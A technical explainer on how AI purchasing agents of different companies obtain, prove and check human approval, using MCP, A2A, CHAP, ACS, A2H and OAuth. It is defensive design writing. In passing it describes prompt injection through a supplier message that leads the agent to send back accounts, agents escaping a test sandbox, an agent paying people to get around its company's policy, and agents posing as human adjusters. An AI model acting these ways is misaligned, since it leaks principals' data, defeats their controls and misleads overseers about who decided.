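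These recommendations concern only the person using the client, here someone at the manufacturer. The supplier's server MUST check its inputs and control access, but MCP, too, has no rule on when the supplier's staff, such as the credit manager, must review a call.

Waiting for that manager is also awkward, because MCP recommends that clients set a time limit on tool calls. The supplier can use an extension for long-running tasks, which the July revision moved out of the core protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In the draft extension, a task can be "working" or "input_required", among other states, but again no separate state exists for a review by the server's own staff.

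Without the extension, the server can reply immediately that it has received the order and that credit approval is pending. MCP labels that reply "complete" because the call has finished. A poorly written client could take the label to mean that the supplier has accepted the order.

### Labels that mark a tool as safe or destructive

MCP servers can attach annotations that describe what each tool does, and a client might use them to decide when to ask a person. The project's blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four annotations and their default values. The last column shows how an honest supplier might label `place_order`.

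| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Honest value for `place_order` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | False, unless the server recognises repeats |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | True | Depends on what counts as outside |

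The second row is a problem for purchasing. An order adds a record and deletes nothing, so the supplier can truthfully label it non-destructive, as the blog post advises for additive operations. But the order also creates an €8,000 debt, and a client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would place it without asking anyone. If the supplier had left the annotations out, the client would have followed the cautious default and asked for confirmation.

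Under the July revision of MCP, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new identifier. If the supplier has already booked the order, one approval could lead to two deliveries.

Annotations also apply to the whole tool, so the supplier can't use them to distinguish an €80 order from an €8,000 one, or payment in advance from credit. The manufacturer itself has to check the values in each call.

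MCP requires clients to treat these labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the blog post, most trust any server that has been installed. A supplier that wants the sale has a reason to make its tool look harmless, so the manufacturer shouldn't rely on the supplier's labels to decide when to skip its own review.

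The rule was a compromise. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference for programmers, is nearly as strict as Hosmer's proposal. It says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

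Tools that are accurately labeled and look reasonable individually can still be dangerous in combination. The blog post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that can open the manufacturer's accounts, read a supplier's messages and reply to them has all three. A malicious supplier could hide an instruction in a message to make the agent send back the accounts. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, some of them aimed at such combinations. The July list of changes includes no new annotations.

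### How an MCP server asks the user a question

Elicitation is MCP's procedure for getting information from the user in the middle of a request. The server answers the tool call with a question, the client puts the question to the user, and the client then repeats the call with the reply attached. If the supplier wants the manufacturer to confirm the payment terms, the main part of its answer could be:

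```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "terms": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Do you accept €8,000, payable in 30 days?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "accepted": { "type": "boolean" } }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

MCP's rules for requesting user input are stricter than its rules for tool calls. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), clients MUST make clear which server is requesting information, let users decline or cancel, and let them review and change a form before sending it. The reply is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", and "cancel" includes closing the window without choosing. This suits prior review because MCP distinguishes a refusal from a missing decision and treats neither as consent.

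A client that filled in the form without showing it to anyone would go against these rules, but the supplier would receive the same "accept" and couldn't detect it. Adding a field for the manager's name wouldn't help, because servers MUST NOT rely on an identity that the client supplies unless they verify it themselves. Servers can also set default answers, so a hurried user may approve terms by leaving a box ticked.

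The server has to use a link instead of a form to collect passwords, payment details and other secrets. The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the link, and the server MUST verify who opens the page. A supplier could use this page to have someone at the manufacturer log in and confirm the order. This gives the supplier better evidence of a human decision than a form does, because the supplier runs the page and checks the login itself.

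However, it fits badly when someone other than the user has to make the decision. To prevent fraud, the server has to ensure that the user who completes an authorisation is the one whose client started it. If the agent runs under a purchasing clerk's account and the clerk forwards the link to the purchasing manager, the supplier should reject the manager's authorisation. Even when the right person logs in, the supplier knows whose account it is but not how much that person may spend. With a link, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the supplier has to check its own records to see whether anyone confirmed the order.

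A supplier may be unable to ask for confirmation through MCP. Clients declare whether they support elicitation, and servers MUST NOT send a kind of question that the client doesn't support. If the manufacturer's agent runs unattended and declares no support, the supplier has to refuse the order, accept it without confirmation or telephone someone.

### Should the protocol decide who must approve?

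There are good reasons to leave approval limits out of a protocol. An €8,000 order is routine for a large manufacturer but could ruin a sole trader, and companies raise their agents' limits as they come to trust the agents. Even a simple universal rule would work badly. If MCP required a person to approve every tool call, an agent checking forty stock levels would need forty approvals, and developers would soon automate them.

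MCP's users also want opposite things. According to the project's blog post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a restricted environment, while large companies want more labels than MCP currently has. A compulsory approval rule would probably drive away those developers.

Another reason is A2A's design principle of "opaque execution". Agents cooperate based on what they declare and exchange, without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. This lets competitors trade without exposing how they work, and helps the manufacturer hide the €10,000 limit, which a supplier could exploit.

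A compulsory "a person approved this" field could still be false. The blog post distinguishes hints, which are useful even when some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are worthless unless they hold. An approval is a contract in this sense, and the blog post recommends enforcing it in the authorisation layer or the software that runs the agent.

These are strong arguments for letting each company write its own rule, but much weaker arguments against a common way to report the result. The supplier could send "waiting for a person at our company" without disclosing its credit policy. A customer could use such replies to probe for the limit, but a two-day delay already suggests a review. With the message, the customer would at least know not to book a lorry yet.

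Common protocols should spare businesses from building each connection themselves, as Axios notes, but leaving the result undefined brings that work back. If every pair among 50 companies had to agree separately on what "approved" means, they would need 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 ÷ 2).

Defenders of the current design can answer that extensions are meant for this. A supplier can mark an extension as required on its A2A agent card, and clients then have to support it. This solves the problem for a supplier with enough bargaining power. But developers adopt optional features unevenly. Many MCP servers still had no annotations a year after the protocol introduced them, and according to the blog post, ready-made clients won't read a private field they aren't built to recognize.

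AGNTCY argues for permissions tied to a single task and cites an OpenAI security test in which agents escaped their restricted environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test is weak evidence that a better approval message is needed, because those agents exploited a software flaw without asking for permission, and a clearer way of asking wouldn't have stopped them. The credit order is a better example because every agent in it would wait and only lacks a standard way to tell the others what it is waiting for.

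It makes sense to let each company write its own approval rule and to standardise only a short statement of the result, including which company still has to decide and whether a person must make that decision. Both A2A and MCP could carry this statement in an extension. Separate specifications, including CHAP, are intended to carry the approval rule itself.

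## Which specifications carry the approval rule itself?

Three specifications deal directly with different parts of approval. CHAP (Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol) records what a reviewer decided and which policy applied. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) contains the rule for when to ask for approval, but it runs inside one company. A2H (Agent-to-Human) sends the approval request to the person. None of them yet lets a supplier read a customer's approval rule and rely on it when the two companies share no administrator.

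### A workspace that describes itself

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared workspace where people, agents and services carry out tasks together. A service called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds accepted messages to an append-only log.

Any participant can call `workspace.describe` before it acts. If the supplier handled its credit sales in a workspace, part of the reply might be:

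```json
{
  "id": "wsp_credit_sales",
  "profiles": ["core/1.0", "review/1.0", "modes/1.0", "routing/1.0"],
  "mode": "trial",
  "policy_uri": "policy://credit-sales/v4"
}
```

In *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*, an October 2026 blog post from the Agentic AI Foundation, Shahid compares this to a room with its rules written on the door. But `policy_uri` gives only the policy's address. CHAP doesn't define a policy's language or thresholds, so an agent can learn that version 4 of the credit policy applies without learning that new customers need approval.

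CHAP puts approval in an optional set of features called the review profile, so a company can support CHAP without ever having a person check anything. The core has seven methods, or types of request: `workspace.describe`; `participant.join` and `participant.leave`, which add and remove members; `task.create`, `task.update` and `task.complete`, which track a piece of work from assignment to result; and `audit.read`, which returns log entries.

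The modes profile widens an agent's autonomy in stages. In shadow mode, the Coordinator records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the output can be delivered, and a person reviews all of it. In production mode, the company's policy determines what needs review. The definition of trial mode doesn't specify whether the review comes before delivery, so a customer who reads "trial" can't tell whether the credit manager will see the order before or after the goods leave.

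The routing profile selects the reviewer and the depth of review, so riskier work can go to more senior staff. In a sample rule that Shahid and colleagues give for agents in production, a person fully reviews critical tasks and any output for which the model reports confidence below 0.70, and spot-checks outputs from 0.70 up to 0.85. The company samples or skips the rest. CHAP doesn't prescribe these thresholds, and it contains no claim that two models' confidence figures are comparable. If the supplier switched to a model that reports higher confidence, the same rule would send fewer orders to a person.

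### Five answers to one draft

Suppose the supplier's sales agent drafts a confirmation for the €8,000 order of cleaning fluid, payable in 30 days, and requests a review. The credit manager can give one of five answers under the review profile.

| Answer | In the credit order |
|---|---|
| Approve | The manager accepts the draft as it stands |
| Reject | The manager refuses credit and gives a reason |
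| Override | The manager approves a changed version, with payment in 14 days |
| Abstain | The manager declines to decide, because the file contains no accounts |
| Escalate | The manager passes the decision to the finance director |

Abstaining, unlike staying silent, leaves a record. An agent can abstain too, and can give a category such as "insufficient evidence" or "authority boundary". The Coordinator then passes the matter to a suitable person or group.

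An override produces the most detailed record. For the change to 14 days, a shortened version might be:

```json
{
  "task_id": "order-17",
  "reviewer": "human:credit-manager",
  "based_on_artefact": { "content_hash": "sha256:7b20..." },
  "intent_preserved": false,
  "diff": [
    { "op": "replace", "path": "/payment_days", "value": 14 }
  ],
  "result": { "total_eur": 8000, "payment_days": 14 },
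  "rationale": "No payment history with this customer",
  "tags": ["new-customer"],
  "policy_refs": ["credit-sales.v4"],
  "ts": "2026-10-05T09:23:40Z"
}
```

The content hash, a digest of the draft, identifies exactly what the manager reviewed. `diff` lists the changes and `result` holds the approved version. `intent_preserved` is false because the manager made a different decision instead of rewording the agent's. Shahid and colleagues want companies to count rewordings and substituted decisions as separate kinds of override, because frequent rewording suggests that the agent decides well but writes badly, while frequent substitution suggests poor judgement.

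The override is final within the supplier. But the manufacturer agreed to 30 days, not 14, so the sales agent has to send the new terms back to the manufacturer and wait for an answer.

CHAP also has a whisper profile for quick questions with a deadline. The agent offers fixed options and a default, which applies if nobody replies in time. This works for choosing between two delivery slots, but for a credit decision, a default of "yes" would reduce prior review to a right of veto. No record can establish that the reviewer paid attention, and Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP does not defend against people who approve without reading.

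### A policy for the purchasing agent

Microsoft developed ACS because companies were scattering their agents' rules across prompts, application code and the settings of different frameworks. A rule in a prompt is hard to enforce because the model reads it in the same input as text that an attacker may control. ACS puts the rules in a policy file, called a manifest, and software outside the model checks them.

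The software that runs the agent, called the host, can consult the policy at eight points: when a session starts, when input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the session ends. For an order, the check before the tool call matters most, because the supplier hasn't received anything yet.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the project's documentation, defines five verdicts:

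- "Allow" lets the action proceed.
- "Warn" lets it proceed with a warning.
- "Deny" blocks it.
- "Transform" replaces the content with an altered version, for instance one without confidential figures.
- "Escalate" obliges the host to send the action to an approval system, or to block it if no such system is available.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent may place orders of up to €10,000 alone, with a total of €25,000 a month, and may buy only from listed suppliers. A shortened manifest, adapted from Microsoft's example of an email agent, could be:

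```yaml
metadata:
  name: purchasing-agent
policies:
  purchasing_policy:
    type: rego
    query: data.purchasing.verdict
    bundle: ./policy
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: purchasing_policy
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
tools:
  place_order:
    type: Tool
```

The manifest tells the host to run `purchasing_policy` before each tool call. The rule itself is in a separate file, written here in Rego, an existing language for access rules:

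```rego
package purchasing

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

order := input.policy_target.value

listed if {
  input.tool.name == "place_order"
  order.supplier in input.snapshot.approved_suppliers
}

within_limits if {
  order.total_eur <= 10000
  input.snapshot.month_spent_eur + order.total_eur <= 25000
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if { listed; within_limits }
verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if { listed; not within_limits }
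```

| Order | Already spent this month | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000, listed supplier | €5,000 | Allow |
| €12,000, listed supplier | €5,000 | Escalate |
| €8,000, listed supplier | €18,000 | Escalate, because the total would be €26,000 |
| €8,000, unlisted supplier | Any amount | Deny |

ACS keeps no state between checks, so the host has to supply the month's spending and the list of suppliers each time, in what Microsoft calls a snapshot. If the host omits an order still awaiting approval from the spending total, the policy will give the wrong verdict without reporting an error. The host must also record which order a manager approved and request approval again if the price changes. When the policy software itself fails, ACS returns "deny".

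An agent can also commit the company without calling `place_order`, by writing "we accept €12,000" in an email. The policy above would block the email because it denies every tool that has no rule of its own. But a purchasing agent that can't write to suppliers is of little use, and once the manufacturer allows email, the manufacturer needs a way to recognise an acceptance in ordinary prose. ACS can pass a text classifier's results to the policy, but the limit is then only as reliable as the classifier.

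### Taking the question to a person

When ACS returns "escalate", somebody has to contact the purchasing manager. Twilio, which sells messaging services, wrote the A2H protocol for this kind of request. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026), by Rikki Singh and Ryan Ferguson, announced it in February, and the company publishes the specification in an open repository, `a2h-spec`.

An agent sends its request to an A2H gateway, which chooses a channel such as text message, email or voice, and returns the answer. The protocol has five types of message. INFORM gives notice, COLLECT gathers information, AUTHORIZE requests approval, ESCALATE hands over to a human operator and RESULT reports the outcome. For the €12,000 order, a shortened AUTHORIZE message might be:

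```json
{
  "type": "AUTHORIZE",
  "agent_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "principal_id": "purchasing-manager",
  "channel": {
    "type": "sms",
    "render": { "body": "Approve a €12,000 solvent order?" }
  },
  "authorize": {
    "action": "place_order",
    "assurance": "passkey.webauthn.v1",
    "ttl_sec": 300
  }
}
```

The `assurance` field requires the manager to approve with a passkey, a login key stored on a phone or computer. The `ttl_sec` field makes the request expire after 300 seconds. The gateway returns the decision with signed evidence. The approval link works only once.

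In this message, as in Twilio's own example of a $450 flight, the structured part names the action, but the price appears only in the text for the person to read. Software that checks the approval later would have to extract €12,000 from that text, unless the company added a field for the price.

ESCALATE has a different purpose. Twilio's example is "Connecting you with a live agent", so the person takes over the conversation instead of approving an action. The same word has a different meaning in each specification:

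| Specification | What "escalate" means |
|---|---|
| CHAP | Pass the decision to another person or group |
| ACS | Hold the action and send it for approval |
| A2H | Hand the task to a human operator |

A company that connects all three should translate an "escalate" verdict from ACS into an AUTHORIZE message in A2H, because an A2H ESCALATE message would send the purchasing manager's order to a support desk.

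In A2H version 1.0, the agent's developer decides when the agent should ask for approval. Twilio's roadmap includes standing approvals with conditions, a way to revoke them, transfers of authority, and approval by several people. The company is waiting for user feedback before adding these features.

A different protocol, also called A2H, does include triggers. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), mostly at the China Telecom Research Institute, propose in *A2H* that an agent contact a person in three cases: its confidence falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed reasoning steps. A request for permission stops the agent until the person answers "allow" or "deny". To find that person, the agent searches a registry of "Human Cards", which list people's skills, availability and contact details. Liang and colleagues demonstrate this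 on one simulated software failure. The two protocols use different messages, so a supplier told "we support A2H" needs to ask which one.

### When the companies share no administrator

CHAP comes closest to a system that several companies could share. The manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier could join one workspace and use CHAP's deliberation profile, which records group decisions. Under an "all approve" rule, the credit manager and the haulier's safety manager would both have to agree before the solvent order went ahead. A quorum would be the wrong choice because two companies could outvote the third on its own risk.

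Someone would have to run the Coordinator, though. That operator can't forge an approval if participants sign their messages. But Shahid and colleagues warn that an operator who alone signs the receipts could show participants different histories, so they recommend a transparency log that someone else controls. A shared log could also expose the manufacturer's spending limit, and CHAP's current draft doesn't fully solve confidentiality.

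Companies that don't want a common operator can keep separate workspaces and connect them through A2A. Each company then keeps its own policy and log, and the supplier learns only what the manufacturer sends. Shahid and colleagues list identity, policy translation, revocation and disputes among the open problems with this arrangement. They also acknowledge that two companies can hold equivalent records but mean different things by them, because CHAP doesn't standardise risk thresholds or decision criteria.

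ACS needs no common administrator because each company runs it alone. The supplier sees neither the manifest nor the verdict. Sending the supplier a copy of the policy would reveal the €10,000 limit but wouldn't prove that the manufacturer's host had loaded that file, supplied the right figures or obeyed the result. A manifest can inherit rules from a file on the web, so a trading platform could publish a common policy for its members. The members would then have the same policy text, but no evidence that any particular member was applying it.

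A2H's signed response is easier to pass on. A supplier that received one could check that somebody approved the request with a particular key, but would still have to find out whether the key belongs to the purchasing manager and whether that manager may spend €12,000. The registry that Liang and colleagues propose might label someone a "legal_approver", but the label alone doesn't show which company granted that authority or up to what amount.

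### Documented use

All three specifications are at an early stage. CHAP is a version 0.2 draft, and Shahid still called it an "open proposal" in October 2026. Its two reference implementations, in TypeScript and Python, support all 39 methods and pass the same tests, but both come from the CHAP project. Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to build a third, and say CHAP still needs pilots across several implementations.

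ACS has better-known backers. In a statement that Microsoft (2026) published in June, IBM Consulting says it has built agents for clients with ACS. KPMG and the network company Aviatrix say they took part in a private preview. These endorsements appear on Microsoft's own pages and include no figures for how many agents run under ACS or how often it stops an action. They concern controls inside a company or its clients' systems. ACS is now in public preview, and Microsoft warns that details of the manifest may change.

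Twilio released A2H with a working demonstration of the AUTHORIZE message. In Techstrong TV's *Standardizing the “Agent-to-Human” Connection*, Zachary Hanif, Twilio's head of AI, said the specification was in its "very early days" and that the company was looking for teams to build it into their frameworks. In *Agent-to-Human (A2H) Protocol Explained*, Emadamerho-Atori also found little real-world adoption.

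### Agents that commission human work

Approving an order takes an employee a few minutes. An agent might also need to hire a stranger, for instance to inspect the drums at the supplier's warehouse. That requires ways to find the person, agree on pay and check the work.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) surveys agentic systems using literature available by 31 August 2026. None of the papers, specifications and products it examined defined a general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying arbitrary human work across institutions. This finding is about commissioning work, so it doesn't imply that protocols for requesting approval are missing. The survey may have missed relevant projects because, as Zhu and Cai note, it is a critical review and not a systematic one.

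They did find a marketplace, RentAHuman, where an agent can search for people, offer a paid task, inspect evidence of completion and release payment. They treat it as one company's interface, not a general protocol. A preprint they cite examined 303 tasks on the site and attributed 99 to automated channels. Some of the posted tasks involved credential fraud, impersonation or getting around authentication checks.

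Such a marketplace could also let an agent get around its own company's policy. If the host blocks the purchasing agent from opening an account with an unlisted supplier, the agent could pay someone to open it. The Rego policy above would stop this, because it has no rule for the hiring tool and denies by default. A manufacturer that wants its agent to hire warehouse inspectors would have to limit the tasks the agent may offer as well as the money it may spend.

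## How can one company check what another company's agent was allowed to do?

A supplier that receives an order from a customer's agent can ask the agent for a signed permission, check that the customer's company issued it, and compare it with the order. The access standard OAuth provides most of the parts for this check, and they work well inside one company. If the two companies have no prior arrangement, though, the supplier may not know whose signature to trust. Even a permission from the right company doesn't show whether a person has looked at the order.

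### What an access token contains

OAuth lets a program use an account without knowing the password. The account holder logs in to an authorisation server and agrees to limited access. The server issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests, and the service that receives them checks the token before acting.

In the €8,000 order for cleaning fluid, the program is the manufacturer's purchasing agent and the service is the supplier's ordering system. The supplier would normally guard that system with its own authorisation server. A token from this server proves that the supplier has let the agent in, but not that the manufacturer allows it to spend €8,000. For that, the supplier needs a token from the manufacturer's server. Its main contents might be:

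```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "exp": 1791192600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://trade.example/purchase-order",
    "actions": ["place"],
    "order": "order-17",
    "total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "8000.00" },
    "payment_days": 30
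  }]
}
```

The supplier checks the signature with the public key of the issuer (`iss`). It checks that the token is meant for its own system (`aud`), so that an agent can't reuse one meant for another supplier. It also checks that the token hasn't expired (`exp`, here 09:30 UTC on 5 October 2026). Then it compares the order it received with the one in the token.

Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, points to a stricter version of OAuth for bank transfers and other high-stakes actions. This version also requires the agent to prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so a stolen token can't be used without the key.

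### A permission for one order

Older OAuth requests use scopes, short labels such as `place_orders`, which covers an €80,000 order as well as an €8,000 one. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), the internet standard RFC 9396, adds the `authorization_details` field for narrower permissions, such as a transfer of €45 to one merchant. When the authorisation server asks a person for consent, it must present everything the program has requested.

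A permission for one order also keeps the agent's €10,000 limit private, because the token contains only a price the supplier already knows.

The manufacturer has to write these permissions carefully, because each object grants every combination of the values it lists. If an object lists the actions "quote" and "place" alongside two suppliers, the agent may get quotes from both and place orders with both. To let the agent get quotes from two suppliers but order from only one, the manufacturer needs separate objects.

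Each company can define its own fields, so Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no standard way to tell whether one permission is broader than another. Suppose the manufacturer has approved payment in 30 days and the supplier now wants it in 14. Software that assumed smaller numbers were safer would allow the change, even though the manufacturer would have to find the money sooner.

A detailed token isn't evidence that a person reviewed the order either. An authorisation server can issue one because a person consented or because its policy for that agent allows the order. If the policy sets a €10,000 limit, the manufacturer's server could approve the cleaning fluid automatically, and the supplier would receive the same order details as if the purchasing manager had reviewed them.

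### Who acts for whom

The example token identifies the manager whose authority the agent is using (`sub`) and the agent itself (`act`). *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can obtain such a token by exchanging the ones it already has. The standard covers both impersonation and delegation. According to Descope, which sells login software, if the agent presents only the manager's token, the new token identifies only the manager (impersonation), but if it also presents its own token, the server can issue one that identifies both (delegation). The manager's token can include a `may_act` field that lists who may make the exchange.

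If the agent impersonated the purchasing manager, the supplier would believe the manager had placed the order personally. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute, reports that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The insurers' logs then show the adjusters as having made those decisions. The report comes from members of the Foundation's working group and gives no figure for how common the practice is.

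Delegation corrects the log but doesn't establish that anyone reviewed the order. The manager named in `sub` may have delegated purchasing to the agent in January and not seen an order since.

Companies also record delegation in different ways. McGuinness (2026) finds in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent it, so companies use private conventions. The draft distinguishes the registered software from the manager and the agent, which is useful when one purchasing product runs many agents.

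### Asking for a fresh login or approval

A supplier may doubt that the manager still has anything to do with the agent. RFC 9470, the OAuth standard for step-up challenges, lets its ordering system refuse the order and demand a more recent login:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300"
```

The agent now needs a token based on a login no more than 300 seconds old. The supplier can also ask for a stronger login method. But a manager can log in without approving anything, so a recent login shows only that the manager was present.

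Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a second kind of refusal, for a token whose permission doesn't cover the request. The ordering system can attach to the refusal the details it would accept, and the agent can copy them into a new authorisation request. For example, if the supplier had added a charge for late payment, the manager could see the charge in a form that software can also check. The manufacturer should still examine these details before showing them to anyone, because the supplier wrote them and wants the sale. Zehavi, of Raiffeisen Bank International, published a later version in June 2026, which was still a draft.

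The manager doesn't have to be at the computer where the agent runs. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, moves the decision to a separate device. For the €8,000 order, the purchasing agent would send these main values to the manufacturer's authorisation server:

```json
{
  "login_hint": "purchasing-manager",
  "binding_message": "ORDER-17",
  "requested_expiry": 3600,
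  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://trade.example/purchase-order",
    "order": "order-17",
    "total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "8000.00" },
    "payment_days": 30
  }]
}
```

The server shows the order on the manager's phone, and the manager approves or refuses it. The agent can do other work in the meantime. South describes three ways for the agent to learn the result: checking periodically, receiving a notice that a decision is ready, or receiving the result directly. If the manager refuses or the request expires, the agent gets no token. CIBA is therefore suitable for prior review, because an unanswered request doesn't count as approval.

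An authorisation server can use CIBA to contact only people it can identify. The manufacturer's server can contact its purchasing manager but not the supplier's credit manager, who also has to approve the sale. The supplier can use CIBA to ask its credit manager, but the standard doesn't link the two approvals.

With CIBA, too, the supplier may be unable to tell whether a person reviewed the order, because a token that the manager approved by phone can look the same as one the server issued under a standing policy. None of the four OAuth and OpenID standards described here defines a field showing that a person reviewed a particular order. Companies can add such a field, but they must agree on what counts as a review.

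### Authority that shrinks along a chain

Agents also pass work to other agents. The manufacturer's planning agent might ask the purchasing agent to buy cleaning fluid, and the purchasing agent might ask a freight agent to arrange delivery. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that each agent in such a chain should pass on only the permissions the next task requires.

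Suppose the planning agent may spend €25,000 a month. It lets the purchasing agent spend €8,000 on order 17, and the purchasing agent lets the freight agent spend €400 on its delivery. An attacker who takes over the freight agent can misuse up to €400 but can't buy anything from the supplier.

If $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of actions open to the three agents, the rule is:

$$P_0\supseteq P_1\supseteq P_2$$

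This limits each grant but not the total. The planning agent could give four purchasing agents €10,000 each, and every grant would be smaller than the planning agent's own allowance. As with split orders, some system has to keep a running total.

Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict an agent's right to delegate. An agent that is good at booking lorries may be bad at judging other agents, so it might need approval from an outside verifier before passing work on to them.

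An agent can narrow a permission by going back to the authorisation server and exchanging its token for a weaker one. The server keeps control, which makes it easier to cancel permissions later, but every exchange takes time. Alternatively, the agent can narrow the token itself. In a format called Macaroons, the issuer starts with a secret key $k$ and an identifier, and each holder can add a restriction $c$:

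$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(k,\text{id}),\qquad s_{i+1}=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_i,c_{i+1})$$

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. When the purchasing agent adds "at most €400, delivery only", it passes on the restriction and the new code, but not the old code. The freight agent can add further restrictions but can't remove the €400 limit, because it would need the old code.

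The receiver checks a Macaroon by recalculating the codes from $k$. This works poorly between companies because a supplier that had the manufacturer's key could create permissions as well as check them. Biscuits, which are similar, use public keys so that a supplier can check a permission without being able to create one.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "Delegation Capability Token" based on either format. Their example gives an agent read-only access to one project folder. They offer it as an illustration and report no test of it.

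Smaller permissions reduce the possible damage but don't settle who pays for it. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent hires a freight broker, whose agent wants to give the load to a carrier that has no contract with the manufacturer. The DeepMind proposal deals with this through "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and get new authority from the human principal. The broker's company would have to honor its agent's promise, so the broker would either accept liability for the carrier or ask the manufacturer first.

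### What is still missing between companies

South found in October 2025 that OAuth works well inside a trust domain, where one authority controls the logins, but may be insufficient when an agent crosses into another company's domain. In one example, a financial agent collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login provider covers all three, so the agent has to prove to the platform that the customer gave it authority at the bank.

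The paper describes draft standards for carrying authority across such a boundary. In the cleaning-fluid order, the purchasing agent would present the manufacturer's token to the supplier's authorisation server. That server would check the token and exchange it for one that the ordering system accepts and that still identifies the manager and the agent. But the supplier's server must already trust the manufacturer's.

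South also found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team. If a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat, it can disclose salaries that the other members aren't allowed to see. OAuth is designed around one person's permissions, and a purchasing agent shared by five buyers has the same problem.

The OpenID Foundation's submission to NIST five months later still listed shared agents and trust between companies as gaps. It described a person's request passing through a personal agent and then a specialist agent to an outside service, which may see only the last agent. Token exchange can record earlier agents in the `act` field, but the receiver must base its access decision only on the current agent. The submission also reported a production system whose tokens lasted four months.

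The submission recommends OpenID Federation for establishing trust. A body that both companies already trust, perhaps a trade association, would sign a statement about the manufacturer's authorisation server and its keys. The supplier's software could follow the signatures back to that body without a separate agreement with each customer. If a signature failed verification, the supplier should refuse the token instead of falling back on an old key. The Foundation is recommending its own standard, and the method needs an authority that both sides accept. An industry exchange may have one, but a buyer and seller whose agents connected through a web search may not.

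*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram's 2026 position paper from the identity-software company WSO2, proposes that agents carry credentials that the other company can check locally, without a shared login provider. That company still has to decide which credential issuers to trust.

The drafts from McGuinness and Zehavi would make delegation easier to read and refusals easier to resolve, but a supplier would still need another way to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar company's authorisation server. On the evidence so far, standards writers have described the gaps between companies in much more detail since October 2025 but have not yet closed them.

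### A limit that changes during a negotiation

A permission can come from the right company and still be out of date. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent's limit fell from $20,000 to $10,000 after the agent had checked it. If the agent obtained a token on Monday and the manager lowered the limit on Wednesday, a $15,000 deal between the two agents on Thursday would exceed the new limit.

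| Safeguard | What should happen on Thursday | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A token that expires after 10 minutes | The agent needs a new token, and the server refuses one for $15,000 | The deal closes less than 10 minutes after the limit changes |
| A revocation notice | The seller has learned that Monday's token is no longer valid and rejects it | The notice is lost, or the seller never arranged to receive notices |
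| A fresh check before commitment | The buyer's system compares $15,000 with the current limit and stops the deal | The agent skips the check, or the limit changes just afterwards |

The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. The agent needs a valid token only when it commits, so it doesn't have to keep renewing one all week. Renewal helps only if the server looks up the limit again, because simply extending Monday's permission would also extend the mistake.

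Revocation can be faster, and the Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a common way to send such notices. But the manager in this example only lowered a limit, and the buyer's software will send no notice unless it treats that change as a reason to cancel existing tokens. South calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents have narrowed and passed on themselves, because cancelling the first agent's access may not cancel the others'.

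The seller could ask the buyer's server whether the token is still active. But Monday's token can remain active after the limit falls, so a correct "yes" wouldn't show whether the buyer permits a $15,000 order now.

The most practical arrangement combines a short token lifetime with the fresh check. Once the terms are final, the buyer's agent requests a token for that exact order, valid for a few minutes and usable once. The buyer's server checks the order against the current limit before issuing the token. The agent can't skip this check because the seller refuses to close without the token.

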